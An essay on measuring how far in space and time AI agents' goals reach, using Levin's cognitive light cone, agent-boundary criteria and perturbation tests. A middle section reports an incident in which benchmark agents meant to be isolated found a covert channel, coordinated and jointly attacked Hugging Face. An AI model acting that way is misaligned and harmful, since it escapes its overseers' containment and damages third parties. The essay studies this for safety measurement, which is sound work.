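# Measuring how far in space and time the goals of AI agents reach

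## What it means for a goal to have a size

The cognitive light cone is the region of space and time that holds the largest goals an agent can represent and work towards. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, introduced the idea in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) as a way to compare agents that otherwise have little in common, such as cells, animals, people, robots and software. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) compare a bacterium, which tracks the sugar concentration around it, with a person, who can buy sugar for a cake and also work towards stable world food prices over the coming century. One of the many differences between them is the size of their goals, which Levin suggests can be drawn.

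Companies now give multi-step jobs to AI agents, which are programs that plan and act with little supervision. The people responsible for an agent would like to know the size of its goal, because an agent trying to finish a spreadsheet this afternoon needs different monitoring from one working towards something much further off.

Levin takes his definition of "goal" from control engineering. A system has a goal if it compares the current state with a target state, acts to reduce the difference, and keeps doing so when something pushes it off course. A thermostat qualifies, because the definition doesn't require consciousness or feeling.

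*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, defends the idea that software can have goals. Some people object that the goal always belongs to the human operator, but the paper points out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The paper uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals where doing so helps to predict it. It also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, rather than a human, supplied it.

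### Levin's diagram

Levin puts time on the vertical axis, with the present in the middle, and compresses the three dimensions of space into the horizontal axis. The agent is at the centre. The past extends below it as far back as its memory goes, and the future extends above it as far ahead as it can anticipate. The places where it can measure conditions and try to change them are to the sides. The boundary marks the most distant events that the agent both measures and tries to regulate. The resulting shape looks something like a spinning top. Its name comes from its resemblance to the light cone of relativity theory, which encloses the events that a signal from here and now could reach, or that could have sent a signal here.

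A tick has a very small shape on this diagram because it has little memory or foresight and is concerned only with what is right next to it. A dog has a good memory but limited foresight, and only local events matter to it. Humans vary a great deal. On average, Levin writes, they have a memory of about 100 years and can anticipate decades ahead, and they often try to change events far away, sometimes on the scale of the planet or beyond.

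How rough these figures are becomes clear from following the dog. In the caption to the 2019 diagram, a dog cannot care about what happens several miles away or in two weeks. In the text beside it the limit is the adjacent town and next month. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, with Levin among them, put it at 100 miles and two months. And Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, uses two months and the adjacent town for a rat. They are illustrations, and Levin is open about this. He calls the scheme "semi-quantitative", says that much more work is needed before anyone can apply it directly to animal behaviour or AI, and warns that finding out the goals of an unfamiliar system is hard empirical work in itself. (He also expects engineered minds to have larger cones than ours eventually.)

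Levin (2022) specifies that distances on the cone diagram stand for the size of the goals a system can represent and work towards, not how far it can sense. The 2019 definition could be read the second way because it mentions what an agent can measure. A radio telescope, for example, picks up signals from other galaxies, but that does not give it a galaxy-sized cone. The later papers also treat the cone's edge as gradual, because an agent is less able to take account of events the further they lie from the present, in either the past or the future.

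The other correction matters more for measurement. Pezzulo and Levin now describe the two-axis picture as a useful approximation to something with many dimensions, including the complexity of the goals and the variety of means for reaching them. These dimensions need not vary together. Their example is the honey bee, which navigates to goals over a relatively large area but has limited depth in time.

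In relativity, the speed of light converts distance into time, so physicists can put both on one scale. Levin's diagram has no such constant, so a cone's size can't be reduced to one number. The extent of an agent's goals can instead be written as a pair (*r*, *t*), for distance and time. Agent A has a larger cone than agent B if both *r* and *t* are at least as great as B's and at least one is greater. By this rule, a human has a larger cone than a dog. But some cones can't be ranked. On Levin's account, the cells of a human body work together to maintain its anatomy for up to about a hundred years, within a couple of metres. The bee's goals extend farther than that in space but not in time, so there is no fact about which cone is larger. Any report on an AI agent therefore has to give the distance and the time separately.

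### Caring about an outcome and being able to change it

A goal's size can also be ambiguous between what an agent cares about and what is physically possible for it. Doctor and colleagues, who come from Buddhist studies, AI research and biology, do the most to clear this up. Their central term is "care", and they say an agent cares about a state if the gap between that state and the present one drives it to act. Each agent has a care light cone, which holds the states it cares about, and a physical light cone, which holds the states it could reach, or could have come from, given its current state.

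Neither cone contains the other, which they illustrate with chess. From a given position, the physical cone holds every position that legal moves can still produce, and the care cone holds the positions that the player is playing for. A player who has lost both rooks and the queen may still hope for a ladder mate, in which those pieces drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. If the player also has no pawn left to promote, that outcome is inside the care cone but outside the physical cone. A win may also lie further down a sequence of legal moves than the player can read. That win is inside the physical cone but, they say, outside the care cone.

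The second half of this example is weaker. A player who misses a distant win still wants to win, but hasn't calculated far enough to find it. A clearer case would be a player who sees a draw and could force it, but has no interest in it. This distinction matters because how far ahead a system computes can differ from how distant its aims are. Many people, for example, pay into a pension every month by a rule of thumb, without picturing any of the thirty years before they retire.

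Their most extreme example of an agent caring about more than it can affect is the bodhisattva vow, the Mahayana Buddhist commitment to work for the good of all sentient beings throughout time and space. On their account, a person who takes the vow has an infinite care cone from that moment, while the physical cone stays human-sized. Anyone measuring goals has to reject this, because if a declaration were enough, a language model instructed to "act for the benefit of all beings" would immediately have the largest goals possible. Elsewhere in the paper they give a stricter test: an agent cares about what it will "actively spend energy on trying to achieve despite perturbations". By that test, a vow counts only to the extent that the person acts on it.

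### Goal scope, capability reach and footprint

With the stricter test in place, the two cones lead to two measurable quantities, and a third turns out to be necessary.

An agent's goal scope is the distance in space and time to the outcomes it is trying to bring about. It is the same as the agent's care cone, if we judge what the agent cares about by where it puts its effort. It is usually smaller than the cognitive light cone, which holds the largest goals the agent could take up. For example, a woman who can plan for her grandchildren still spends part of the morning trying to catch a bus.

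Capability reach is how far away in space and time an agent could bring about outcomes if it tried. The physical cone is too broad a measure of this, because it includes every outcome the rules allow. A beginner and a grandmaster playing from the same chess position have the same physical cone, but the grandmaster can bring about many more of the outcomes in it.

Footprint covers the places, systems and periods that an agent's actions actually change, intentionally or not. Doctor and colleagues do not give it its own cone, but an agent can have very large effects without having a large goal. Cyanobacteria oxygenated the Earth's atmosphere while regulating little beyond their own chemistry. A footprint can even exceed capability reach, as when a careless driver causes a forty-car pile-up that he could not have caused on purpose.

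*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes part of the same division. It rates AI agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's power to affect its surroundings, and it depends on what the agent can do there and how consequential the surroundings are. A medical AI that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor has less efficacy than one that administers the treatment through a connected device. The paper separates efficacy from the goal, much as capability reach is separate from goal scope. Goal complexity differs from goal scope because a complex goal can be small in space and time. Winning a game of Go, for example, is a complex goal that involves one board and takes an afternoon. Because the paper rates efficacy in advance, as potential, it has no dimension for what an agent actually changed.

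A hypothetical case shows how far the three can diverge. An exporter of electric bicycles uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries. On Monday the firm tells it to get forty containers from the warehouse to the port by Friday, with no lorry waiting longer than an hour. The agent can write to the port's booking system. For convenience, somebody also gave it write access to the firm's account with a shipping line, which lets it change sailings up to six months ahead at every port the firm uses. The agent swaps two container numbers, so a load of lithium batteries sails under the papers for a load of bicycle frames. Inspectors at the first foreign port hold the ship to search it. The ships behind it lose their berths, and the timetable at three ports takes a month to recover.

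| | Distance | Time | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal scope | Warehouse, road and home port | Five days | What the agent works to restore when something blocks it |
| Capability reach | Every port the firm uses | Six months | Its permissions, and tests of what it can do with them |
| Footprint | Three foreign ports | A month | Records of what changed |

Each row can change while the others stay the same. Without the swapped numbers, the footprint shrinks to some lorry movements near the home port, though the agent's instruction and permissions are unchanged. If the firm closes the agent's access to the shipping line, capability reach shrinks sharply. If the firm instead tells the agent to reduce freight emissions over ten years, and the agent actually adopts that goal, goal scope grows to a decade, which may be well beyond anything the agent can deliver.

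An investigator who saw only the harbour records might conclude that the agent had some plan involving foreign shipping. The investigator could check by telling the agent on Wednesday that the ship is under detention, then watching what it does when free to respond. If it goes back to its lorries, delaying the ship was not part of its goal. An investigator could just as easily make the opposite mistake. An agent whose goal concerns a date next year may leave no trace until then, so having few effects so far is poor evidence that its goal is near.

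### The parts of an AI agent

So far we have treated "the agent" as a single thing, the way a dog is. But a software agent is made of parts, and someone can replace any of them.

The central part of an AI agent is its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI model as a computer program, often learned from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. In the agents discussed here, the model is usually a language model, which takes in text and produces text. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once, and none can access the others' contexts unless other software passes them along.

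An instance works from its context window, a limited stretch of input that holds its instructions, the work so far and any documents it has opened. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that a model acts only on what is in this window. The model also attends well to only a limited amount of that content, so designers filter and condense material before adding it.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in this sense, for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Engineers sometimes distinguish the scaffolding from the "harness". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for assembling the agent before the first request arrives, and "harness" for what runs afterwards, passing on tool requests, condensing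 the context and saving the state of the work between turns. Here, "scaffold" covers both. A tool is anything the scaffold operates at the model's request, such as a web browser, a command line or a port's booking system. Stored memory consists of files or databases outside the model that outlast the context window.

In one turn of the delivery agent, the scaffold gathers the instruction, a summary of Monday's work and the latest list of free slots, and feeds them to the model as text. The model replies with text that includes a request, in a set format, to book the 14:00 slot for container 17. The scaffold recognises the format, sends the booking, adds the port's confirmation to the context, and runs the model again. When the context window fills up, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary and may save some of it to a file.

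In a design like this, the working copy of the goal is text that can change. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that tool outputs can become later context, retrieved material can become memory, and compression can remove or preserve critical facts. If Tuesday's summary keeps "move the containers to the port" but drops "by Friday", the goal no longer has a deadline, even though the model hasn't changed since Monday. Capability reach also depends on more than the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools. A figure for how far "the model" can reach therefore means little without a description of the scaffold and permissions it had.

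The lower half of Levin's diagram, which represents the past, is also harder to apply to an AI agent than to a dog. A dog's memory is in its brain, while an AI agent's is split between a context window that may cover a few hours of work and stored files that last until someone deletes them. The model's training text may include accounts of events from thousands of years ago, but it is doubtful that this text should count as memory. Someone who has read Thucydides can also recount the Peloponnesian War, and few people would say that reader's memory reaches back 2,400 years.

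### The order of the steps

The measurer first decides which of these parts count as the agent. A single instance that stops after an hour has a different past and future from a succession of instances that share a memory file. The measurer then identifies the goal and how distant an outcome it covers. Without this step, the later numbers describe only ability. *Math for AI safety* points out that the time horizon tracks behaviour on benchmark tasks without defining what a goal is. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

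Once the agent and the goal are fixed, one can first measure the length of task the agent can complete. The next measurements are its persistence, which is how long it keeps and acts on a goal across running time, interruptions and memory limits, and its planning depth, which is the number of future steps it represents and uses when choosing its present action. After these come its influence on the future, which information theory expresses in bits, and the extra distance that tools and networks add. The human and institutional baselines come last because they have to go through the same procedure as the machine. The figures of two weeks and two months for the dog would not hold up under that procedure.

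## Deciding what counts as the agent

Suppose the bicycle exporter redesigns its delivery system. One instance, the orchestrator, is told to get forty containers to the port by Friday. It starts a separate instance for each container, tells it only to get that container from the warehouse to the port, and closes it about three hours later. An auditor who treats each of these instances as an agent will find forty agents with goals a few hours away, while an auditor who treats the whole system as one agent will find a single goal five days away. The two auditors can agree about every event in the logs and still report very different goal scopes.

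A third auditor might add up the running times. Forty jobs of three hours come to 120 hours, or five days, but the match is a coincidence. With eighty containers, the sum would be ten days, even though everything would still have to reach the port by Friday.

### The candidates, from smallest to largest

The smallest candidate for the agent is a single forward pass, in which the model takes in the text so far and computes the next token (a word or part of a word). A pass takes in no new information once it has started, so it can't respond if a lorry breaks down halfway through. It therefore fails Levin's requirement that a system keep correcting itself when something pushes it off course, and it has no goal scope. The computation may still take later words into account, but that counts as planning depth rather than goal scope.

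Correction becomes possible once the scaffold feeds each token and tool result back into the context, so a single conversation is the smallest unit that can have a goal in Levin's sense. That goal can reach well beyond the end of the conversation. For example, an instance might spend ten minutes arranging for a solicitor to give a child a letter on her eighteenth birthday, which is years away. However, once the conversation closes, the instance can do nothing if the solicitor loses the letter.

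With stored memory, a later instance can pick up where an earlier one stopped. The unit is then the succession of instances plus the files they share, and its goal can keep receiving corrections for as long as the files last and something keeps starting new instances. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes such a project. Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked in parallel on one shared codebase without active human intervention, and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Anthropic reports roughly 2,000 sessions in total. If the agents split these equally, each ran about 125 sessions, one after another, with the same compiler as the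 goal throughout.

A team under an orchestrator has at least two goal scopes. In the redesigned delivery system, the goal of the instance for container 17 extends three hours ahead, while the team's goal extends to Friday. The team's goal also covers a larger area if different members handle the warehouse, the road and the port.

The set of all instances of a model is a much less natural unit. The instances share the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training, but one may be translating a menu while another schedules lorries. As a set they have no goal, so there is no goal scope to measure. If training had given every instance the same long-range goal, each would individually have that goal's scope, and running a thousand of them would not extend it. Whether they would work together on that goal is a separate question.

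The largest unit that could count as the agent is the AI plus the people who run it. Together, the exporter and its delivery system are trying to sell bicycles for years to come. Institutions can themselves be agents (see the section on human and institutional goals), but an auditor who chooses this unit must not attribute the firm's goals to the software.

### Criteria for drawing the boundary

Levin defines an individual by its ability to pursue goals at some level of organisation. He compares the living world to nesting dolls, with molecular networks inside cells, cells inside tissues and organs, and organs inside organisms, and he finds flexible behaviour at every level. More than one level can therefore be the right answer when we ask which one is the agent. For example, the instance for container 17 and the team it belongs to are both agents.

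Part of Levin's evidence that many cells can act as one comes from embryos. An embryo has to switch on different genes on its left and right sides so that the heart and other organs end up in their usual places. When experimenters disrupt the earlier steps in this process, each side takes on a left or a right identity at random. If each cell's identity were set independently, each side would contain a mixture of the two, but all the cells on a side take on the same identity. Levin reports a similar pattern in frogs whose pigment cells can turn into melanoma. Chance determines which animals this happens to, but within one animal all the pigment cells convert or none do.

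To test whether a team of AI instances has a goal of its own, one can change the circumstances of one instance and see whether the others adjust. For example, the team has such a goal if the lorry for container 17 breaks down and the instances for containers 18 and 19 give up their slots to it. This is a better test than giving the team a choice that could go either way and looking for speckling, because copies of one model with the same prompt may make the same choice without communicating.

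The number of individuals can also change. When experimenters cut an early embryo in half, it grows into two normal bodies, and Levin treats cancer as a case of cells no longer following the body's plan. Splitting one agent into two is easy in software. Copying an instance along with its memory file produces two agents that share a history but may diverge afterward.

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer and colleagues (2020) start from persistence rather than goals. They propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its future. They measure this with mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the aggregate's current state reduces uncertainty about its next state.

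A small example shows how this can pick out a group. Instances *A* and *B* each hold one bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each keeps its bit from one step to the next, then *I*(*A* now; *A* next) = 1 bit, and the same is true for *B*. The pair carries forward the sum, 2 bits, so treating them as a pair adds nothing. Now suppose that they swap bits at every step through a shared file. *A*'s present state no longer helps predict its next state, so *I*(*A* now; *A* next) = 0, and the same is true for *B*. The pair still carries 2 bits forward, so the information persists in the pair but not in either instance alone.

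Under this criterion, the codebase in the compiler project is part of the agent, because each new session starts without the last session's context and most of what continues between sessions is in the files. But a hard disk full of holiday photographs also carries a great deal of information into the future, so after using the criterion to identify what lasts, an investigator still has to find out whether that thing is trying to do anything.

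*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal test instead, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. In its smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it starts going left. By this test the mouse is an agent, and a rock that happens to block a pipe is not, because the rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

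Their procedure also separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so it valued its position only as a means. Decisions then belong to the same agent if they serve the same outcome valued for its own sake. The 2,000 compiler sessions are therefore one agent if they would all adapt to produce a working compiler, but many agents if each would adapt only to pass the test it is working on.

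The thermostat has a goal by Levin's test but isn't an agent by this causal one. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the finished policy is frozen and only the training process would adapt. For an AI company's products, the agent could then be a training process that runs for months rather than an instance that runs for an hour, and the goal under study would be whatever the training rewards.

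Language-model agents are harder to classify than a frozen game-player because they can read about a change. If the port announces that the "confirm" button now cancels bookings, an instance that reads the notice can stop pressing it. The instance then follows a different rule on this job, even though its weights are the same. That is arguably enough for it to count as an agent in a study of that job.

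The result of the causal test also depends on how detailed the description of the system is. An actor-critic learner has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed description, Kenton and colleagues find two agents, because the actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly and the critic's goal is to predict correctly. In a description with fewer variables, they find one. Whether an orchestrator and its team count as one agent or several would probably also depend on the level of detail.

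The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a user is talking to in a chat. He favours something tied to the single conversation, a thread that runs through its turns. A particular machine is an unpromising answer, because a provider may run successive replies on different servers, and each server handles many people's chats. If each session of the compiler project was one thread, the project involved about 2,000 individuals. That may be the right count for asking whether the thing a user talks to has beliefs or interests, but it is less useful for measuring goals, because the compiler remained the goal from one thread to the next.

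So the same project contains one agent, one agent with a codebase inside it, or about 2,000 agents, depending on the criterion. Levin says there is probably more than one useful definition. His own is the natural starting point for goal scope because it is about goals, but it is easy to apply too generously, since an observer can describe almost any busy group as working towards something. The causal test helps catch this by checking whether the parts would act differently if their actions no longer served the supposed goal.

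An orchestrator's description of its team is evidence about the team, but it may be wrong, so asking the orchestrator where the agent ends won't settle the matter. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that, for a very general model of physical systems, no component can form a complete representation of the whole, even with extra layers of monitoring.

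### 950 agents for 21 hours

Whether the unit is one agent or the whole group makes a very large difference for a search that Anthropic reported in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the agents analysed over 200,000 sequences and that researchers then validated the finding with laboratory tests.

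If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they used 19,950 agent-hours. That equals about 2.3 years of continuous running by one agent, or about ten human working years of 2,000 hours each.

| Unit | How long it ran | What it was working towards |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | The time to compute one token | Nothing, in Levin's sense |
| One agent | Up to 21 hours | Assessing its part of the data, about 210 sequences if the shares were equal |
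| All 950 agents | 21 hours | Finding something new anywhere in the databases |
| All instances of Claude | No single figure | Nothing in common |
| The agents and Anthropic's biologists | Longer than the search, since the lab tests came afterwards | Finding new protein families and learning what they do |

The 2.3 years appear nowhere in the table because nothing in the search lasted that long. Computer scientists who study parallel programs distinguish the work, which is the total amount of computing, from the span, which is the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. When *N* agents run for *T* hours, the work is *N* × *T*, but the span cannot be longer than *T*. One agent running for 2.3 years would do the same work as the 950. Its last decision, though, could depend on something it found two years earlier, and its goal would have to survive everything that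 changed in between. None of the 950 had to hold on to anything for more than 21 hours. Similarly, if 950 people watch the same two-hour film, they have watched for 79 days between them, but nobody has had to follow a plot for longer than an evening. (METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a related rule for measuring task length, which is that many short tasks are not one long task.)

Running agents in parallel extends capability reach. A team can act in many places at once, and it can finish a search in a day that would take one agent years.

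The 21 hours are how long the team ran, which is not its goal scope either. As with the solicitor's letter, a short run can aim at something distant. Crediting these agents with a goal such as a new gene-editing tool in ten years' time would require evidence that the goal shaped their search. Such evidence could be that they passed over a new system because it would be useless for editing genes.

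The compiler team was about a sixtieth the size of the enzyme group, but it is better evidence of a goal that lasted. Its later sessions had to build on code from earlier ones, so the order of its 2,000 sessions partly mattered. If the enzyme agents mostly worked on separate sequences in parallel, most of them could have run in any order without changing the result.

Whether the biologists belong inside the unit depends partly on how much they guided the search, which is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the scientists gave "only high-level direction", and Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, likewise describes the AI as working mostly on its own. But CNN (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral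 research at the University of Copenhagen, thinks people probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, the intentions of a few biologists were part of what kept 950 agents looking for the same kind of thing, and a unit that leaves those biologists out does not contain the whole goal.

### When a shared goal makes one agent

In July 2026, a group of AI agents that nobody had set out to assemble attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. It had given each of them its own task and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them came across a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged over 70,000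 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. *Math for AI safety* cites this case as its example of a goal that came from another AI agent.

The model is the wrong unit to treat as the agent here, because the group included instances of two models and left out most of the instances that OpenAI had launched. About 95% of the participants were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

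In several ways the group behaved like a single agent. On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board heard from a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and gave it its notes. The newcomer went on to direct hundreds of other agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, including holds and vetoes. In one case, the agent in charge of a shared resource stopped responding when the resource needed replacing. Another agent announced a countdown to allow for vetoes, received none, and replaced the resource. When the first agent returned, it thanked the other agent and left the replacement in place.

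In other cases, the agents talked about coordinating but did little of it. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Others ignored holds, and some overwrote each other's work. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that these AI readers may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

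The most striking evidence is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for what they called the "collective", much as a cell dies for the good of the body. But many of these volunteers had little to lose, because they had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own utility might already be near zero. Another agent devised a kind of experiment that many others then ran for the group's benefit. It set up one of its own but removed it minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought it would probably pass and did not want to risk failing.

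A shared goal can't be enough to make one agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure assigns decisions to the same agent whenever they connect to the same valued outcome, so it would count two strangers as one agent if they each voted for a candidate because they wanted that candidate to win. The proof that the procedure works excludes such cases by assuming that separate agents have no valued outcome in common, so we can't use it to determine whether the agents on the message board were separate.

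The outcome of a conflict between the group's goal and a member's is better evidence of what counts as the agent than the origin of the goal. The origin doesn't settle the question, because employees get goals from a manager and remain separate people. In a healthy body, the cell nearly always gives way. On the message board, some members gave way and others didn't, and those who did often had the least to lose. On Levin's nested view, the group was a loosely organised agent whose goal was a general way of getting passing marks, and its members were agents that each still had a task to pass. Both kinds of goal reached no more than days ahead, and having 700 participants did not extend either of them.

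Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board dropped. This is a poor natural experiment for testing whether the group could survive the loss of its leaders, because so many ordinary members stopped too that activity would have fallen whether or not anyone was holding the group together. The handover on 9 July is better evidence, since the work carried on after one agent passed it to another.

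### What to report

A report of an agent's goal scope should specify which unit was measured, how the instances in that unit share information, and whether the goal survives when the unit's parts are replaced. It should list the unit's instances, stored files and any people precisely enough for someone else to draw the same boundary.

The running time to report alongside the goal scope depends on how the instances share information. If they can't read each other's results, it is the length of the longest single run. If they work in relay through shared files, and later sessions use what earlier ones left, it is the elapsed time from the start of the first session to the end of the last. The report can also give total agent-hours as a measure of effort.

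One can test the effect of replacing a part. On Wednesday, the exporter could stop the orchestrator and start a fresh instance with the same memory file. If the new instance resumes getting containers to the port by Friday, the goal did not depend on the old instance. The exporter could then repeat the test without the file. If the new instance cannot determine what the lorries are for, the file was part of the agent. If it emails the operations manager to ask, and the lorries are moving again by lunchtime, the manager was part of the agent too.

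## Identifying the goal and how distant an outcome it covers

The firm told its delivery agent to get forty containers to the port by Friday, and if someone asks the agent what it is doing, it will probably repeat this. The instruction and the agent's answer are both evidence about its goal, but either could mislead. The agent might be working towards forty booking confirmations, which normally accompany forty delivered containers but could occur without them. Or it might be working towards something beyond the port, such as getting bicycles into the shops by November. In an ordinary week all three goals lead to the same bookings, so we can't tell from the logs which one the agent has.

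Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they want. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete situations. Goal scope depends on where an agent puts its effort, so the evidence for it has to come mainly from revealed preferences.

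### Running a perturbation test

In a perturbation test, an investigator blocks or changes an agent's path and sees which outcome it works to restore. Levin argues that a system's origin and material are poor guides to how much agency it has, and that it takes experiments to find out. In a simple feedback system, a setpoint encodes the goal, such as the temperature set on a thermostat, and an engineer can rewrite it without knowing how the system will reach the new goal. A language-model agent has no such setpoint, and although anyone can read its instructions, its training may have given it other goals. The investigator therefore has to infer its goals from the disturbances it corrects.

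The investigator starts by writing down rival goals that would lead to different behaviour if circumstances changed. The next step is to block the usual route to the target while leaving another route open. After that the investigator moves the target itself, in time or in place, and finally disturbs things further and further away to find where the agent stops correcting. For the delivery agent, the changes and predictions might look like this:

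| Change on Wednesday | Goal: forty confirmations | Goal: containers at the port by Friday | Goal: bicycles in the shops by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port's website starts confirming slots that don't exist | Carries on booking | Looks for real slots | Looks for real slots |
| The ship will now sail from another port, 80 km away | Carries on booking | Sends lorries to the old port | Sends lorries to the new port |
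| A foreign railway announces a strike in three weeks' time | Ignores it | Ignores it | Looks for another route inland |

Each change needs a control, since the agent may ignore the strike because it can't do anything about it. In the control run, the firm asks the agent to find a way round the strike. If the agent succeeds when asked and does nothing otherwise, the strike probably lies outside its goal. If it fails when asked, the test shows nothing about its goal. The investigator also has to check that the agent has read the announcement.

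The result is a range for the agent's goal scope. If an agent reroutes for a strike three weeks away but ignores one ten weeks away, its goal scope is at least three weeks and probably less than ten. Rerouting should cost the same in both cases, because otherwise the agent may ignore the later strike only because rerouting is too expensive.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a small version of this test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid with walls, one move at a time, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The researchers then rotated the grid, reflected it, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes move the target without making the task harder, and none of them made a statistically significant difference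 to the model's performance. The model was evidently heading for the goal square wherever it was, rather than repeating a fixed route.

In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It did so every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Someone watching only the runs with the door would not have noticed this, because the model needed the key in those runs.

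An agent can also miss its goal because it is wrong about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, so many of the mistakes may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. I put limited weight on this figure.

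Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's choices somewhat better than the reconstructed one did (about 87% against 82.5%). Editing the activations at any single layer the probe had read did not change the model's behaviour.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An investigator with several candidate goals may want to score them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which quantifies Dennett's intentional stance.

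To compute MEG, the investigator picks a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent is supposed to want it. An agent with that goal might pursue it well or badly, so the method considers every level of success. For each level, it takes the policy that achieves that much utility and is otherwise as random as possible ("maximum entropy" means maximum randomness). It then keeps whichever of these policies best predicts the agent's actual choices, and compares it with blind guessing:

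MEG = max *E*[ Σ ( log *q*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *q*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a candidate policy takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of actions available. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, *E* is the average over its actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the candidate policies.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A 50/50 prediction averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum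 for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour is just as far from chance.

The investigator needs the agent's policy or many recordings of its behaviour, a choice of which outcomes to consider, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment. These requirements are easy to meet in a small grid but may be impractical for an agent that books lorries. The choice of outcomes matters a great deal because any agent that acts predictably gets the top score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. Scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore mean little.

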